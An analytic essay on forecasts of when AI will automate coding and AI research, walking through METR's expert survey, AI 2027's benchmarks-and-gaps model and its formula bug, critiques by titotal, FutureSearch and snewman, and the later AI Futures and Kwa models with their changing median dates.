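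Both groups thought growth in computing power was unlikely to speed up much, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software. Under Greenblatt's split, making overall progress three times as fast would require R&D to go four times as fast, which by his formula takes a researcher uplift of about 12. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to do 92% of the work to produce that uplift. An estimate of around 20% for a threefold speed-up in overall progress by 2029 is therefore not especially cautious.

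The survey is weak evidence for any exact number. It had only 18 participants, their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and METR found signs that some had understood the definitions differently. Estimates can also differ because they concern different events. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. That estimate assumes such an explosion is already under way and has no 2029 deadline.

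METR's participants also said their forecasts would hardly change if AI beat human experts on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day. Many already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027, and one doubted that it captured the novelty and open-ended planning that would speed up AI research most.

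## The benchmarks-and-gaps model of AI 2027

METR's survey suggests that RE-Bench differs a lot from real research. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch listed the obstacles they thought remained and estimated how many months each would take to overcome. Their benchmarks-and-gaps model starts when an AI system saturates RE-Bench and ends when a leading company has a superhuman coder.

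AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. A company with 200 research engineers could run 6,000 agents, which could do as much coding as 180,000 top engineers. The agents must handle coding in every researcher's specialty, but people may still think up the experiments and decide which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company, though the definition doesn't require it.

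### The steps of the calculation

1. Draw a date for the saturation of RE-Bench from the forecaster's range.
2. Draw a length for each of seven gaps, in months of progress at the pace of 2024, and add them up.
3. Work through the total, raising the pace as AI contributes more to research.
4. Slow the pace from about 2028 or 2029, when the forecasters expect spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.
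5. Subtract the time by which a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, with a median of 1.2 months.

Repeating these steps thousands of times gives a spread of dates. The forecasters can add the gaps because each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so a system has to pass them in order. The gap lengths are correlated, so a run with one long gap tends to have others.

The table gives the median length of each gap in months at the 2024 pace.

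| Gap | What the AI must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete well-specified projects of about a month, with 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
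| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Overcome anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Even in the shortest of the three forecasts, getting from a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder takes more than two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. The typical simulated total is longer than the sum of the medians, because most ranges extend much further above the median than below it. Lifland's range for missing feedback, for example, is 0.8 to 45 months.

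### Which gaps rest on data

The forecasters had the best data for the time horizon and for cost and speed. They estimated the rest much less rigorously.

For the time horizon, Lifland guessed that an AI that saturates RE-Bench would succeed at about 60% of eight-hour tasks. METR had found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon about fivefold. Lifland estimated that going from 60% to 80% shortens it by a factor of 3.5, which leaves an 80% horizon of around two and a half hours. The milestone is tasks of about a month, but the forecasters entered a range of 8 to 1,000 hours, which has a median of only 89 hours. Reaching 89 hours takes a little over five doublings. At the median doubling time of three months, that is 15 or 16 months, close to the simulated medians of 18 and 16 months. The doubling time is largely a judgement, with a range of half a month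 to 18 months.

The estimate for large codebases uses the same trend. In METR's tasks, the number of lines of code rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. Lifland treated the move to larger codebases as a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings at three months each. He then halved the result because the task's other demands would stay the same.

RE-Bench lets a solver check its score at any time, but most real work provides no such feedback. Jurkovic estimated that keeping the best of many attempts, which depends on that score, was worth four to eight months of progress. He took this to be a third of the whole feedback gap, which put the gap at 12 to 24 months. He then halved that figure because AI would already have closed part of the gap by learning to do long projects. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but he entered a median of three months, partly because he thought training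 on easily checked tasks might carry over well to other work. Lifland multiplied three rough ranges together and asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result.

For cost and speed, the forecasters started from falling prices. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance typically fell 50-fold a year, and one comparison on RE-Bench suggested a much faster fall. Lifland concluded that a 30-fold reduction would take between 0.1 and 4 years. In December 2025 a correction explained that this reasoning was wrong, because a superhuman coder needs both more copies and more speed. If a 30-fold gain in speed is worth a 30² = 900-fold gain in the number of workers, as in the square-root rule for serial and parallel uplift, then the total requirement is

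30 × 30² = 27,000 times as much parallel labour

On that basis, Lifland would have estimated a gap of 0.7 years (about 8 months) from the RE-Bench data, or 1.9 years (about 23 months) from Epoch's data. Both are longer than his original median of 6.9 months.

The estimates for the other three gaps rest almost entirely on judgement. The forecasters estimated that the gaps for parallel projects and specialisation would be short because they expected AI systems that had reached the earlier milestones to have most of the necessary skills. The third gap covers unknown problems, so no data can determine its length, yet FutureSearch made it its second-longest.

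### How much AI helps along the way

Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30% in 2022–2024. He expected that when RE-Bench is saturated, progress would be 5 to 60% faster than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. The forecasters give the example of AI that makes many researchers 50% more productive. Because computing power is scarce, they thought this might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster.

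Greenblatt's later formula, with its labour exponent of 0.55, would turn the same productivity gain into 25% faster algorithmic progress. AI 2027's fairly cautious estimate of 15% implies an exponent of about 0.34. AI 2027 also assumed that algorithms accounted for half of all AI progress in 2024 and computing power for the other half, so AI progress as a whole would be only 7.5% faster.

They expected a much larger effect from the superhuman coder itself. Jurkovic's median estimate was that it would make algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast as without AI, and Lifland's was 8.5 times. The simulation gradually raises the multiplier from its value at saturation to one of these figures. The path of this increase matters a great deal because most of the gaps lie between saturation and the superhuman coder.

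### The coding error

The forecasters wanted the gain from AI, meaning the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially. If m₀ is the multiplier at the start, m₁ the multiplier at the end and x the fraction of the gaps already crossed, the intended formula was

m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^x

The code left out the subtraction and addition of 1, so it actually calculated

m(x) = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x

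In the forecasters' example, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through, the intended value is 1 + 0.1 × √75 = 1.87, but the code gives 1.1 × √7.73 = 3.06.

| Fraction of the gaps crossed | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| ¼ | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| ½ | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| ¾ | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The code gave AI an 83% gain a quarter of the way through, when the forecasters had intended 29%. The error was easy to miss because both versions start and end at the same values.

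In a simplified run, AI saturates RE-Bench at the end of 2026 and every gap has Lifland's median length. The multiplier applies to half of progress, and the other half continues at its old pace. With the code's formula, the 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months, and the company has a superhuman coder internally in October 2028. With the intended formula, they take about 28 months, and the date is March 2029.

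The forecasters estimate that the full effect shifts the median by about nine months. This is more than in the simplified run, probably because simulated gaps tend to be longer than the sum of the medians, which gives the error more time to build up.

The error came to light when titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, ran the formula backwards in time in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The formula put the multiplier in 2022 at around 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. The intended formula cannot fall below 1. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) acknowledged the bug and said that the results fit the past much better without it. They also admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it.

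### The dates and the revision of May 2025

The table shows the median year for a superhuman coder in the original forecasts. The last column includes the forecasters' adjustments for things outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy.

| Forecaster | Model's median | 80% interval | Median after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
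| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2033 |

None of the adjusted medians is 2027, the year the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, the scenario's authors originally chose 2027 because it was the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. When he later moved his median to early 2028, they kept the date because each still considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year. The most likely year can be well before the median if the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Each author put the probability of a superhuman coder by 2027 at about 20% or more.

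In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. A better treatment of diminishing returns accounted for eight of the 15 months. The new version assumes that each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so a company has to keep doing more research to maintain its pace. New assumptions about growth in the number of researchers added four months, and new assumptions about growth in computing power added two. Raising software's initial share of progress from 50% to 55% took off three months.

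The revision did not fix the coding error. In the forecasters' companion model, which simply extends the time-horizon trend, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in May, and fixing the error then moved it to November 2029. A similar nine-month shift would put the benchmarks-and-gaps median at the end of 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo call such corrections normal in a young field and note that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is still about 30% in the companion model, down from 55%.

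### FutureSearch's case for longer gaps

FutureSearch accepted the method and roughly agreed about when RE-Bench would be saturated, but its forecast is later because it estimated longer gaps. Schwarz, who worked on FutureSearch's forecast, compared its medians with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's. The biggest difference, 14 months, was in the gap for missing feedback. AI companies train their models on feedback from people, other models or tests. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, training AI to do it can hardly take much less time, because people would need about that long to produce training examples or check the results.

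The estimates for large codebases differed by eight months. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a change of 20,000 lines as a longer version of a small change, while FutureSearch thought it was a different kind of task that might require new training methods and artificial training data. FutureSearch also expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year instead of 50-fold, which added seven months to its estimate of the cost-and-speed gap. It added another ten months for unknowns, mainly because a large team of agents would have to divide up the work, communicate and combine the results.

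Schwarz's point about six-month projects is weaker if AI can learn to do long projects by practising short ones. Greenblatt's trials in 2026 suggest that it can, at least when tests show whether each part works. But his estimates also support a long feedback gap. He estimates that the time horizon is 40 to 60 times lower on random tasks from an AI company than on easily checked ones, a difference of between five and six doublings. At three months per doubling, closing the gap would take 16 to 18 months, which is close to FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months and far above the other two forecasters' estimates of three and six months. This comparison is rough. It probably overstates the gap because Greenblatt's random tasks include some that need original ideas, which a superhuman coder may leave to people.

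### Curves with little data behind them

titotal's main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this a probability of 45%, slightly more than Jurkovic did. In such runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

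The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon less than four years after it starts, whatever the initial horizon. titotal cites a Reddit user who changed the initial horizon in the companion model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model is much less sensitive to this assumption, because the curve covers only the first gap. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 15 months at a constant rate and about 12 if each takes 10% less time than the last. titotal agrees that the effect is small here, but objects that the more complicated model contains more guesses.

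As one example, titotal noted that the simulation never uses the logistic curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. It draws the saturation date from the forecasters' own ranges, so RE-Bench has little influence on the model's dates except through the forecasters' intuitions. Lifland defended using judgement on top of a fitted curve, but agreed that the text should have made the adjustment clearer. He also conceded that the model might do better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons.

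titotal also drew six curves that could each be defended as a fit to METR's data, some of them by setting aside certain points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique and said they liked it. They disagreed about what to do next. titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on a model without strong theoretical reasons or a good record against data. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone deciding whether to start law school already relies on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

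The AI 2027 forecasters also defended faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, and now think they should have given it a higher probability. Their first argument is that an AI more capable than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth could never reach. Their second is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project should need little extra ability to manage a two-thousand-year one.

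The first argument depends on how one defines the horizon. AI 2027 points out in its notes that METR measures the AI's success rate, not whether it does better than a person. If even a very capable AI fails more often on longer tasks, its horizon stays finite. Neither argument establishes when growth should start to accelerate. If the horizon shoots up only after AI can do decade-long projects, a milestone that requires a one-month horizon would arrive no sooner.

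### A bet against Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the LessWrong user snewman objected to the size of the speed-ups. AI 2027 forecasts that after the superhuman coder arrives, AI research will go 25, then 250 and finally 2,000 times as fast. snewman argued that this would require AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. If AI doesn't speed up tasks that make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

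In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Greenblatt replied that the milestones already rule this out. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher must be better than the best people at whatever part of research would otherwise hold it back. He thought computing power would be the serious limit, unless AI could choose and run experiments well enough to learn far more from each one.

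In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), snewman accepted this reading and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But a milestone that requires AI to be good at everything is harder to reach, so the difficult tasks delay it instead of reducing the speed-up afterwards.

Greenblatt's answer is less convincing for the superhuman coder, which has to excel only at coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, Amdahl's law limits their uplift to a factor of 2. By Greenblatt's own formula, making algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast requires a researcher uplift of about 22, and making it 8.5 times as fast requires about 49. The forecasters' figures therefore hold only if AI also helps greatly with other work, or if abundant code replaces much of that work. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the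 first superhuman coder to be a decent judge of experiments too, which may account for part of the difference.

The simplified run lets us compare this objection with the dispute over the gaps. The table shows the calendar months from saturation to a superhuman coder inside the company. The figures use the corrected formula and leave out the slowdown after 2028 and the lead of internal models.

| Gap lengths | Final multiplier of 8.5 | Final multiplier of 2 |
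|---|---|---|
| Lifland's medians | 28 | 36 |
| FutureSearch's medians | 49 | 63 |

Cutting the final multiplier from 8.5 to 2 adds eight months with Lifland's gaps, while using FutureSearch's gaps adds 21 months. Speed-ups matter more in the full simulation, where some gaps are very long. titotal found that removing the speed-ups from the original version made Lifland's median four years later.

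snewman had two broader objections. One was that projects of this kind nearly always take longer than their planners expect. Lifland replied that such a correction would have made his own past forecasts worse. Three years earlier his median for artificial general intelligence had been around 2060, and he had since brought it forward to about 2031. The other was that the estimates depend on tidy, self-contained tasks, while the hard part of research may lie in the messy ones.

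Lifland expected the difference between tidy and messy work to shrink as tasks get longer. A coding project that takes months has few intermediate results that are easy to check, so an AI able to finish one should also be able to handle vague goals and poor feedback. Greenblatt's trials are evidence against this, since his AI agents did months' worth of work but still prioritized poorly. The agents got feedback from tests they had written themselves, so they never had to learn to work without it.

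## Models anchored on time horizons and on measured speed-ups

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of AI 2027's timeline models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It uses a simulation of research at a leading AI company, rather than a list of gaps to cross, and lets AI change the pace of that research as it improves. The new main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it more exactly as an AI that, running on 5% of the company's computing power, would alone get as much coding done as today's human programmers would without AI. That is much less than AI 2027 required of a superhuman coder, which had to match thousands of top engineers working at 30 times their normal speed.

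### The loop

The model repeats the same steps throughout the simulation:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do.
2. AI agents and human programmers together supply a certain amount of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and the computing power set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The experiments raise software efficiency. The size of the gain depends on how hard new ideas have become to find and on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
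5. Software efficiency multiplied by training computing power gives the new level of effective compute, and the calculation returns to step 1.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE contain much the same loop as the AI Futures Model. The main difference is that they estimate the effective compute needed for full automation by starting from comparisons with the human brain, while the AI Futures Model extrapolates a benchmark. The older, brain-based approach no longer gives especially late dates. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the Full Takeoff Model's median date for artificial general intelligence moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

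Once AI has taken over coding, research taste becomes the main limit. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researchers and makes human researchers unnecessary. Progress after that depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, taste improves slightly too slowly, so if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Progress can still be fast in the other 62% because growing computing power also helps.

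### Two points on the automation curve

A logistic automation curve has two unknowns, so the forecasters need two points to draw it. They estimate the first from the uplift that programmers get from AI now, which implies how much coding AI already does. The second is the Automated Coder, where the curve reaches 100%. To find it, they guess how long a time horizon the Automated Coder needs, extend METR's trend to that length, and read off the effective compute at that point.

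In a simplified version that uses Amdahl's law, the early-2026 setting of 1.8 times as many engineers means that AI does 44% of the coding. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumes, and that the curve would level off at 105%.

| Time until the trend reaches the required horizon | Coding automated after one year | Uplift after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 66% | 2.9× |
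| 2 years | 83% | 6.0× |

A guess about AI that is still years away therefore also affects the forecast of how much AI will speed up programmers next year, which makes the guess testable. If the speed-up after a year were only threefold, a forecaster who expected full automation within two years would have to reconsider.

### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's median inputs, AI 2027's time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031, three to five years later. The forecasters broke down the larger difference, between the versions of the two models that assume faster-than-exponential growth.

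| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | about 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |

The two years in the top row have two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, as if β were 0 in Jones's equation, and it overstated AI's effect in the years before the milestone. The coding error accounts for half of that overstatement, and optimistic interpolation between today's AI and the superhuman coder accounts for the rest.

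Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay comes directly from new measurements, which showed 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs implied. Most of the delay comes from changes to the model, so it is weak evidence of whether AI progress in 2025 was disappointing.

### One input that moves the date by 21 years

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets how much growth in effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs compared with the one before. Every doubling needs the same growth if the factor is 1, but if it is below 1, each needs less than the last and the horizon grows faster than exponentially. In his research note for METR, Kwa points out that changing this factor alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

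The effect is so large because it compounds over many doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

An 80% horizon of half an hour has to double about 12 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table assumes that effective compute grows steadily and that the first doubling takes four months.

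| Factor d | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 months |
| 0.9 | 29 months |
| 1 | 48 months |
| 1.05 | 64 months |
| 1.1 | 86 months |

The range is even wider in the full model, because a slow trend continues into the years when the forecasters expect computing power to grow more slowly, which delays it further. Past data can't narrow the range much. Three doublings take 12 months at d = 1 and nearly 11 months at d = 0.9, and measurement noise can easily hide that difference.

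Kokotajlo tried the change on his own December forecast. His inputs gave 2029 for the Automated Coder with faster-than-exponential growth and 2034 with exponential growth. Exponential growth gave 2030 if he also assumed the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models. He preferred the faster-than-exponential version for theoretical reasons, but he did not treat the recent acceleration as evidence for it, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and nobody expects faster-than-exponential growth on those. He thought a better explanation was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He thought they couldn't keep expanding it at that rate.

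He was also unsure which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or about 41 months at four months per doubling.

### Measuring long horizons

The trend is also becoming harder to observe. To measure longer horizons, METR has to create longer tasks and pay skilled people to complete them, which costs more. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or had begun to shoot up. In May 2026 METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A working year is seven doublings beyond 16 hours, and a model anchored on the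 trend has to extrapolate all seven.

Kokotajlo noted two other problems with the measurements, though he guessed that neither made a huge difference. The people who timed the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones, so an hour of human work does not mean quite the same thing for short and long tasks. METR also fits a curve to a model's results at all task lengths, so improving on some tasks can shorten a model's measured horizon.

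A larger problem may be the choice of tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on METR's trend imply. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that horizons are two or three times shorter on random tasks from AI companies than on METR's tasks. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicts. A shorter horizon would not by itself delay the Automated Coder much. If the horizon on real work is always three times shorter than on METR's tasks, the delay is only 1.6 doublings. Slower growth would matter much more, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish that growth is slower.

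### New anchors in August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They kept the time horizon as one of three forecasting methods and added two others, based on coding uplift and company revenue. Each forecaster weights the methods and combines the results.

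The uplift method uses the current level and growth rate of uplift to set the position and steepness of the automation curve. The forecasters can then use the curve to find the capability at which AI takes over all coding, rather than having to choose it themselves. They gave this method the most weight because they had a clearer idea of the uplift at full automation than of the corresponding time horizon or revenue. However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift if someone had measured it carefully every six months.

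In their revenue method, Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its models' capability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is about a year's progress. They extend this relationship to guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow and use 5 to 7 times a year as their median for the current rate. If revenue grew sixfold a year, a company would need 15 months to reach ten times its present revenue and 31 months to reach a hundred times.

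Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company could earn far more by selling the same model to more people, without getting any closer to automating its own research.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had chosen the inputs by judgement before calculating the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he settled his inputs for it.

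### The forecast in three numbers

The simple uplift model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals.

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

wait = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028.

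AI that only equals the human staff can still give an uplift of 20, because people and AI can divide the work. Suppose a job takes programmers 100 hours, with 95 spent on ordinary tasks and five on the hardest ones. AI does the ordinary tasks in almost no time but needs 100 hours for the hardest. Either would take about 100 hours alone, so a company would be indifferent between them. If the programmers do the hardest tasks and the AI does the rest, they finish in about five hours, which is an uplift of 20.

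The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's numbers at a time.

| Changed input | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift now: 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift now: 1.7 | 4.8 | 24 months | August 2028 |
| Uplift now: 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time: 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time: 9 months | 4.2 | 38 months | October 2029 |
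| Uplift at full automation: 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift at full automation: 100 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |

Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible current uplift. The 4 and the 3.5 months come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and 32 is the median in the full model. The nine months and the uplift of 100 are only for comparison.

The uplift at full automation is the hardest of the three to know in advance, but it has the smallest effect. Raising it fivefold adds just a year to the wait. The present uplift matters more when it is close to 1. The gain has to double more times to take uplift from 1.04 to 2 than from 2 to 20, so a forecaster who can't tell a 4% gain from a 100% gain can't date the milestone to within two years. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, which is harder to measure than the present uplift because it requires at least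 two good measurements of uplift at different times.

The full model adds two opposing effects. Its automation curve would level off above 100%, so the gain grows faster than exponentially near the end. But the company's computing power and staff may grow more slowly in later years.

### Kwa's eight parameters

In February 2026 Kwa had already built a model without the time horizon, with eight parameters in place of 33. It covers AI research and development as a whole, without separating coding from research taste. Its automation curve never reaches 100%, and one task can't replace another. The main equation combines the pieces from Amdahl and Jones:

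S' = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks automated and C is computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half of them, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute. The share f rises with effective compute, C × S, along the logistic curve.

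| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
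| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

In the median simulation, AI does 99% of the work in 2032. A simplified run with every range set to its midpoint gives a similar result.

| Start of year | Share automated |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% |
| 2027 | 59% |
| 2028 | 77% |
| 2029 | 88% |
| 2031 | 97% |
| 2033 | 99% |

Software progress slows in this run, from fivefold efficiency growth a year at the start to a little over fourfold at the beginning of 2029. Without further automation, the rate would have dropped to about 3.5-fold, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. AI still reaches 99% because effective compute continues to grow at close to its old rate.

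Kwa found that the date depends most on β and 1/v, and that the median moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. Labour's share of the exponents has little effect, because computing power and automated labour are both growing fast and either can drive progress. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

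That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for the inputs. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The small model is easier to understand than the one with 33 parameters, but their agreement is weak confirmation because Kwa took much of the structure and some of the inputs from the larger model.

Kwa simplifies his model by combining labour and computing power in a Cobb-Douglas function, which makes his dates earlier. The AI Futures Model uses a CES function, in which each is slightly less able to replace the other. Lifland told Kwa the reason for this choice was that under Cobb-Douglas, infinite computing power would bring infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he found implausible. Kwa was less troubled by this, because he thought a company with unlimited computing power might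 reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and could then develop in months algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's computers. He also argued that the choice matters little in practice, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models, and hardly changes in trajectories that reach 99% around 2034.

Kwa's assumptions lead to the same kind of growth as Kokotajlo's three numbers. Under Amdahl's law, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so

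uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (E / E_half)^v

The right-hand side is Kwa's logistic curve again, so the gain from AI doubles at regular intervals if effective compute, E, grows at a steady rate. If E grows 13-fold a year, the doubling time is 4.9 months on Kwa's fastest curve, 9.2 months at the middle of his range and 13.6 months on his slowest. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is therefore almost the shortest that Kwa considered.

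They also forecast different events. An uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work, and an uplift of 100 means that it does 99%. The extra 2.4 doublings take a year at Kokotajlo's pace and 22 months at the middle of Kwa's range. Kwa's forecast also includes research tasks other than coding, which AI may take over more slowly. These differences explain most of the gap between 2028 and 2032 without any disagreement about how the loop works.

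### How the dates moved

The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates have changed. The milestones differ, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to achieve than an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | early 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
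| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates include adjustments for what the model leaves out. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030, and he added more than a year and a half, mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added one year.

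AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the earlier dates in its April forecasts mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

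Lifland's dates stayed about two years later than Kokotajlo's. According to AI Futures Project's blog, their biggest difference outside the model's inputs is intuition: Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents points to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. Since August, all the project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as they technically can, with no government or industry slowdown.

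The largest change came in November, after METR had investigated research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

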